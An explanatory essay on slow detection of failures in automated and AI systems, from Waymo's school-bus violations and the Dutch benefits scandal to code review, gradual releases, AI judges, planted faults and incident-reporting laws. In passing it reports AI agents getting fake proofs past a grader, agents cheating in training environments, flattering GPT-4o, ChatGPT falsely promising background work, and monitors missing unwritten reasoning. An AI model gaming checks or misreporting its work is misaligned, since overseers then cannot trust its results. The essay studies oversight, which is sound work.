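American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes slowed or stopped, then drove on before the bus turned off its signals. Waymo described the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a report from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety.

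After video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car passing a bus, the school district in Austin, Texas, reviewed footage from its own bus cameras. It found violations going back to the first week of the school year, in August, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*. Until that review, nobody had looked for a pattern.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Cameras in Austin record the first violations |
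| September 22, 2025 | A Waymo car passes a stopped bus in Atlanta |
| October 17, 2025 | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| November 5, 2025 | Waymo writes to the Austin district about software updates |
| November 17, 2025 | Waymo finishes updating all affected cars |
| December 1, 2025 | Waymo receives its 20th citation in Austin |
| December 10, 2025 | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 cars |
| January 12, 2026 | Another car passes a bus in Austin |
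| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the repair worked |

The district complained that five of the first 19 violations came after Waymo's reassuring letter of November 5, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. The district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while children travelled to and from school. Waymo "disagreed with our risk assessment and refused", a district spokesperson told Community Impact (2025). The company believed its update had made the cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A pause during those hours would have protected the children on the buses even before anyone found the cause.

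The January violation involved a different kind of error, a wrong answer from a remote worker. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, says the car stopped for the bus and prompted the worker, who was in Michigan, to confirm whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus. After the November update, a person's wrong answer could still cause the same violation. By late January, the Austin district had counted 23 incidents, according to Education Week (2026).

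In November 2026, NHTSA said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The update may still have helped. More people were watching for violations by then, and the count is hard to interpret without knowing how many buses the cars met before and after the update. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), which also notes that NHTSA's query is not a finding.

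Slow noticing caused only a small part of this delay. If the district had checked its footage in August, Waymo might have started on a repair about a month sooner. But the violations continued for at least eight weeks after the company said the update was complete. The district told Waymo about the 20th citation within days, so the company had reason to know that its repair was inadequate, but it kept the cars running.

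### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, thousands of families fell into debt because the tax authority wrongly treated them as fraudsters. From 2013, the authority used a risk model to help choose which childcare benefit applications its staff should check. The model gave each application a score, and not having Dutch nationality could raise it, as Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The official who reviewed a high-scoring application wasn't told why the score was high.

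Families lost money through the authority's decisions, not directly through the score. The authority could stop a family's payments during a check and demand the whole benefit back if it found even a minor error in the paperwork. Parents who had received the benefit for several years could suddenly owe tens of thousands of euros.

In 2014, the authority stopped payments to around 300 families who used the same childminding agency in Eindhoven. A fraud team had targeted the agency, so the model didn't cause this part of the scandal, but the families faced the same harsh rules as people the model had selected. The families objected and went to court, where judges mostly upheld the demands for full repayment.

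In March 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors didn't follow the advice. That August, the National Ombudsman published a critical report on the case and also recommended compensation, but the Ombudsman can't force the government to pay.

Journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing for answers. In 2019, the government admitted that it had wronged the Eindhoven parents, the country's highest administrative court abandoned its strict reading of the repayment rule, and the minister responsible resigned. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary inquiry published *Unprecedented Injustice* that December, and the whole government resigned in January 2021.

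The state acknowledged what it had done to the families about five years after the first of them complained, and more than two years after its own lawyer had told it what it had done. Repairing the harm took even longer, because the tax authority could switch off a model but had to assess each family's losses separately. It was still working through claims in 2025.

The claim holds for the discrimination, at least as far as outsiders were concerned, but not for the debts. Parents who got repayment demands knew they had lost money, but they had no way to discover that nationality had affected a risk score. An outside audit in 2013 could have revealed this and perhaps stopped the authority from using the model. People inside the authority already knew, because they had chosen nationality as a factor. The parents had described the debts accurately from the beginning, and an audit of the model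 wouldn't have changed the repayment rule that turned small errors into ruinous debts.

Google DeepMind researchers saw a small version of the same problem among AI agents trying to prove theorems. One agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. After the group had solved 37 problems legitimately, this trick helped the agents clear the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fakes, warning others or filing complaints, but they couldn't stop the cheating because the researchers had given them no tools to do so.

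### More software flaws than people can patch

In ordinary software, AI has made flaws so easy to find that people often can't fix them fast enough. Maintainers such as Torvalds have had trouble just handling their inboxes, and somebody then has to write a patch for each real flaw, test it and persuade users to install it.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, shows how far finding flaws can outpace fixing them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. The model found one flaw that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. When Anthropic announced the project, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. Many maintainers had only just received a report or hadn't yet received one, so the figure is a better measure of how much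 there was to fix than of how quickly flaws were being fixed.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the existing trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. The increase in reports therefore can't all be due to Mythos, and weaker models had already been finding many flaws. The jump in exploitation makes the backlog more dangerous, because an attacker can turn a known flaw into a working attack before the maintainer fixes it.

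Patching in a hurry can also break things. Suppose one patch in 500 breaks something important. A company that installs ten patches a month has about a 2% chance of a serious breakdown each month, while one that installs 200 has about a 33% chance. In November 2026, after a run of outages at large companies and government agencies, the Associated Press reported that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI and that the patching itself can cause glitches. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. There was no evidence that the outages were connected, and Microsoft said its own did not stem from AI, so hurried patching may explain only the NSA outage.

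The backlog exists partly because people noticed these flaws so late. If someone had found the OpenBSD flaw in its first year, the programmer who wrote the code could probably have fixed it in an afternoon. If other such flaws had also been found early, maintainers would have dealt with them one at a time instead of receiving decades' worth at once. This explanation of how the backlog arose is convincing, but it is less useful for deciding what to fund now, since a project with 500 unread reports gains more from another maintainer than from another tool that finds flaws.

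Evidence from ordinary software applies well to the conventional code around an AI model. The two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent were in this kind of code, and OpenAI fixed them within a business day. AI companies have an easier job in one respect, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can replace it for everyone at once, while maintainers of a free software library have to wait for thousands of other organisations to install each patch.

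The comparison is weaker for a model's behavior, which is harder to diagnose than a conventional flaw. Microsoft's engineers took longer to resolve incidents in generative AI services than in other services. But the agents that Chen and colleagues tested greatly reduced several named failures within two days. If such agents work as well on the largest models, AI companies may avoid the backlogs that volunteer maintainers have, at least for failures that someone can measure.

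## What would have found these failures sooner

Noticing sooner would have done little about the Dutch families' debts, but it could have shortened many of the other failures. Ways to notice sooner range from automated code review to legal deadlines. Developers have tried only a few of these on real failures, and all of them have drawbacks.

### Running a new check on an old failure

Engineers can test a new check by running it on a failure that the old checks missed, which is called back-testing. After a bug made Claude Code lose its reasoning, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the changes that had introduced the bug. The reviewer found the bug when using Claude Opus 4.7 but not when using the older Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had to give the reviewer the right code repositories, because the bug arose where three parts of the system met.

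This is good evidence that a reviewer could find the bug by reading the code, but weaker evidence that Anthropic could have found it in March. Opus 4.7 came out on April 16, six days after the fix. Anthropic had begun preparing Claude Code for the model a few weeks before the release, so it may have had a good enough reviewer in-house while the bug was live.

Hindsight also made the job easier, because Anthropic knew which changes to examine and could work out which repositories mattered. One success in one attempt is compatible with almost any success rate on other bugs. In some back-tests, the newer model's training data may include an account of the failure, though this is unlikely here because Anthropic didn't publish the cause until a week after it released Opus 4.7.

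A back-test that includes only faulty changes can't reveal false alarms. Suppose that 10 of a company's 10,000 code changes contain a serious bug, and that a reviewer catches nine of them but also flags 2% of the harmless changes. Engineers will get about 209 alarms, of which about 200 are false. A fairer test would hide old bugs among harmless changes from the same period and give the reviewer only the information available at the time.

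Anthropic's engineers mark fewer than 1% of the reviewer's findings as incorrect, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. This low rate of false alarms is encouraging, but some doubtful findings probably go unmarked, and the figure doesn't count bugs that the reviewer missed. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, reviewing 1,000 changes a week would cost a company about $1 million a year.

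Developers can avoid hindsight by writing down a prediction before they know the answer. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4 by replaying old ChatGPT conversations with the new model, although they updated their method after its release. Across several releases, when the rate of a misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For types of forbidden content, where a comparison was possible, the replay was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

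But for GPT-5.4, the replay was no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It did better mainly on the rates that changed a lot. Developers most need to know about those rates, so the method is still useful, but they can't tell in advance which rates will change a lot.

### Releasing to a few users first

A gradual release gives an update to a small share of users and widens the share if nothing goes wrong. It limits the damage from any fault, even one that nobody notices during the trial. Whether it helps anyone notice a fault depends on the fault's size and how many users complain.

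Suppose that users normally complain in 1.0 of every 1,000 conversations. An update adds 0.2 failures per 1,000 conversations, and every added failure draws a complaint, so the rate rises to 1.2. By the formula for comparing two separate groups, an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.001 × 0.999 + 0.0012 × 0.9988] / 0.0002² ≈ 430,000 conversations per version

However, Potts and Sudhof found that users reacted openly in only 12% of the failed conversations they studied. If 12% of the added failures draw a complaint, the complaint rate rises only from 1.0 to 1.024 per 1,000 conversations, and detecting the rise takes about 27.5 million conversations. That is 64 times as many as if every added failure drew a complaint, though the harm to users is the same.

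For a product with 10 million conversations a day, a trial on 1% of them would take this long:

| Added failures per 1,000 conversations | Share that draw a complaint | Conversations needed per version | Length of trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 430,000 | 4 days |
| 0.2 | 12% | 27.5 million | 9 months |
| 1.0 | 12% | 1.15 million | 12 days |

Comparing the trial group with all other users, instead of with a group of the same size, would roughly halve these times. Relying on filed complaints would lengthen them, because the 12% includes any visible reaction in the chat and far fewer people file a complaint. Repeat complaints would also lengthen them, because ten complaints from one annoyed user are weaker evidence than complaints from ten people.

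If a small trial runs for a few days with no reported problems, that rules out only a large or very obvious fault. A bigger trial finds faults faster but exposes more people to them. A trial can also measure the wrong thing, as OpenAI's did with the flattering version of GPT-4o.

Anthropic has promised gradual releases and "soak periods" for any change that might make Claude Code less capable. During a soak period, a change runs for a while before the company widens its use. Anthropic hasn't published evidence of how well these measures work. They delay good updates as well as bad ones, and several gradual releases at once could make complaints as hard to trace as they were when three changes to Claude Code overlapped. To trace them, the company would need to record which version produced each conversation that a user complained about.

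### Letting AI read the records

A developer can look for failures in conversations without waiting for complaints. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used AI judges to search old ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood got worse. Without being told which failures to expect, the judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something to cause the change and grouped similar cases together.

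A test that examines a single answer could easily miss failures that become clear only from what the user writes afterward. One user asked ChatGPT for a small program to delete data from a spreadsheet, in words that could mean either certain cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and didn't suggest a backup, and the user lost all their data. In another conversation, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, while the user waited for hours.

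Models were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for their behavior in conversations where the user's mood worsened. The judges also picked up differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, including GPT-5's colder tone. This is a reasonable check on the method, but people had already noticed those differences.

The search starts with users who seem unhappy, so it may never find a person who cheerfully accepts a false answer, although Sheahan reports that the judges found some problems that users apparently hadn't noticed. Replaying randomly sampled conversations avoids this problem but has trouble with rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the lowest measurable rate for a behavior at about one in 200,000 messages.

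Both methods use only conversations from people whose settings let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. They could not have found a fault that affected only attached files, for example. Including all these conversations would close some of the gaps, but it would take away the extra privacy that some people had asked for.

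Removing names doesn't fully protect privacy, because attackers can sometimes work out who wrote an anonymous record. Keeping records longer adds to the risk, but it also lets a company search them again with better tools, which it can't do if it deletes conversations after a month. In Sheahan's tests, GPT-5 was a better judge than two older OpenAI models. The oldest, o1, had been released only a year earlier and wasn't good enough for the job.

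Outside researchers can replay public conversations instead. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the collection that Potts and Sudhof studied. Their estimates of how often models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Their predictions of which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is useful for a rough comparison, but WildChat users rarely asked for the long, independent work that agents now do.

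Training records raise fewer privacy problems, and users can't complain about failures that happen during training. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning by scanning past training runs, as Redwood Research notes. In a separate project, OpenAI had a monitor read an agent's reasoning and actions while the agent trained on programming tasks. The agent had found two ways to cheat that affected nearly all the training environments. Such a monitor can miss what the model doesn't write down, and it can make the same mistake as the model, as Anthropic's monitor did when Claude mistook a real network for a simulation.

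### Planting faults on purpose

A silent alarm may mean that nothing is wrong or that the alarm doesn't work. A developer can find out which by planting faults and counting how many the alarm catches. For example, Anthropic could send 0.8% of the requests in a copy of its service to the wrong servers and see whether anyone notices. In its account of the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promises many new checks, but no drill of this kind.

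The closest published evidence comes from Sheahan's test of the AI judges. The test set combined real conversations with examples from red teamers, and contained more bad behavior than ordinary use does. Human experts had labelled how serious each problem was, so Sheahan could count the judges' misses and false alarms. OpenAI has also built 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, that measure how easy a model is to monitor.

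These tests stop when the software raises a flag, but a fault can still get lost afterward, as it did when Anthropic's auditing agent summarised its notes on the trained saboteurs. A full drill would continue until someone with the authority to act understood the problem, so it would also measure how long acknowledgement takes.

The number of planted faults matters too. If a monitor catches 18 out of 20, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. It would have to catch 29 out of 29 to show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 90%.

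Planted faults can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose engineers plant 50 faults, and testers who don't know about them find 40 of the 50 along with 20 real faults. If the testers find real faults at the same 80% rate, there were about 25 real faults and about five are still hidden. The estimate is too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, which is likely for failures that nobody has thought of and so nobody can plant.

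Drills take time from the people who answer alarms, and a planted fault could harm users if it reached the live product. Running them on a copy of the service avoids most of that danger, but a copy has no real users, so these drills can't test whether the company listens to complaints.

### Legal deadlines

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, within these times:

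| Law | When the clock starts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | The developer determines that an incident happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours |
| European Union, AI Act | The company becomes aware of the incident | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |

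California's wording comes from the copy of the law at Counsel Stack, New York's from the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), and Illinois's from Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). All three states allow only 24 hours for reporting if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Each of these deadlines starts only after somebody at the company has noticed something. Cutting the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours brings a report forward by 12 days, but doesn't help with a fault that goes unnoticed for six months. The "reasonable belief" standard is better than one that requires certainty, since a company with strong evidence can't delay its report until it has finished investigating. But a company that doesn't look for failures will have less to report, so the duty to report could discourage it from looking.

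Most of the failures in the earlier sections wouldn't count anyway. California's definition, which New York also uses, covers four kinds of event:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and people die or are injured
- a catastrophic risk causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and people die or are injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and clearly increases catastrophic risk

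Only the last can apply before anyone is hurt. A biased photo cropper or a forgetful programming assistant is far outside this list.

New York will also let the public report incidents, which could alert the state before the company notices them. Its office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. Individual reports from developers will be exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2028. California's first annual report is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, so there are no results to judge yet.

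Illinois goes further by requiring large developers to have annual independent audits from January 1, 2028. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish a summary within 30 days of receiving the audit. The law firm says the audits cover a model's risks and safeguards, while the Illinois Senate Democrats say they cover compliance with the law. An auditor who only checks that the required documents exist is unlikely to find a failure that the developer missed.

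An annual audit is also slow. When a fault appears at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average, and the faults in Claude Code lasted 34 days or less. Audits are better suited to long-lasting problems, such as the training errors that affected one model after another.

### Learning from near misses

In the United States, aviation hazards can be found before they cause a crash because pilots and air traffic controllers can report near misses in confidence to a program run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, so people have a reason to reveal their mistakes. A company that reports an AI incident may mostly expect trouble.

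*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) found no widely used near-miss reporting system for AI. The EU's definition of a serious incident excludes near misses, as do many other definitions. Before Google's Nest camera reached customers, testers found that it mistook some Black people for animals. Outsiders know this only because somebody told a newspaper. A confidential report could have prompted other camera makers to run the same test.

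Near misses in AI may be harder to share than those in aviation. A pilot can describe a close call without revealing the aircraft's design, but a useful report about a training error may reveal how a company trains its models. Investigators of incidents involving agents may also need private material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation, and information about the tools an agent used. These records mainly speed up diagnosis, but they can also show that other users had the same problem.

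Sidhu and colleagues say the lack of standard requirements for monitoring and reporting is a significant gap. Companies and regulators don't agree on what counts as an incident, when one ends, or whether a repeat of the same failure is a new one. The European Commission's draft form has fields for the dates when an incident started, ended and was detected, but doesn't define them. "End" could mean the day engineers fixed the system or the day people stopped being harmed.

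The proposed form has fields for the same three dates, defines each one, and lets the reporter mark it as known, estimated or unknown. This would supply the detection date that public databases lack. But the form has no field for the date the developer accepted that the failure was real, so a month of ignored complaints would be hard to see.

They also suggest that companies set targets for their average time to detect an incident, with consequences such as an outside audit if they miss them. This is the only proposal here that puts a deadline on noticing failures. But the average can include only incidents that somebody detected, so a company that never looked for slow, silent failures would score better than one that searched its old records and found a two-year-old fault. The time taken to detect planted faults would be a better target, since the company knows when each one started and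 can count the ones nobody found.

### What each measure could have caught

The middle column lists only what somebody has tried. The next column is inferred from how each failure worked.

| Measure | Tested | Might also have caught | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated code review | Found Claude Code's lost-reasoning bug, in hindsight | The averaging error in TRL | $15–25 a review, and time to read the findings |
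| Replaying old conversations | Would have revealed calculator hacking, in hindsight | GPT-4o's flattery; OpenAI's goblins | Use of private conversations |
| Gradual release | OpenAI's trial missed GPT-4o's flattery | Obvious faults, such as Claude's foreign characters | Delay to good updates |
| AI judges reading conversations | Found known differences between GPT models, and cases such as the deleted spreadsheet | Claude's misrouted requests, if users showed frustration | Privacy |
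| Scanning training runs | Found OpenAI's accidental grading | Anthropic's larger grading error | Building and running the scanner |
| Planted faults | Measured AI judges and Anthropic's audits | Gaps in monitors that watch for crashes but not for bad answers | Staff time, and the risk of a fault escaping |
| Reporting deadlines | No published results yet | The same failure at a second company | Paperwork, and a possible reason not to look |
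| Annual independent audits in Illinois | Not before 2028 | Training errors that last through several models | Auditors' fees and access to secrets |
| Confidential near-miss reports | Long used in aviation, but not widely for AI | Flaws that another company had already caught | Protecting the people who report, and trade secrets |
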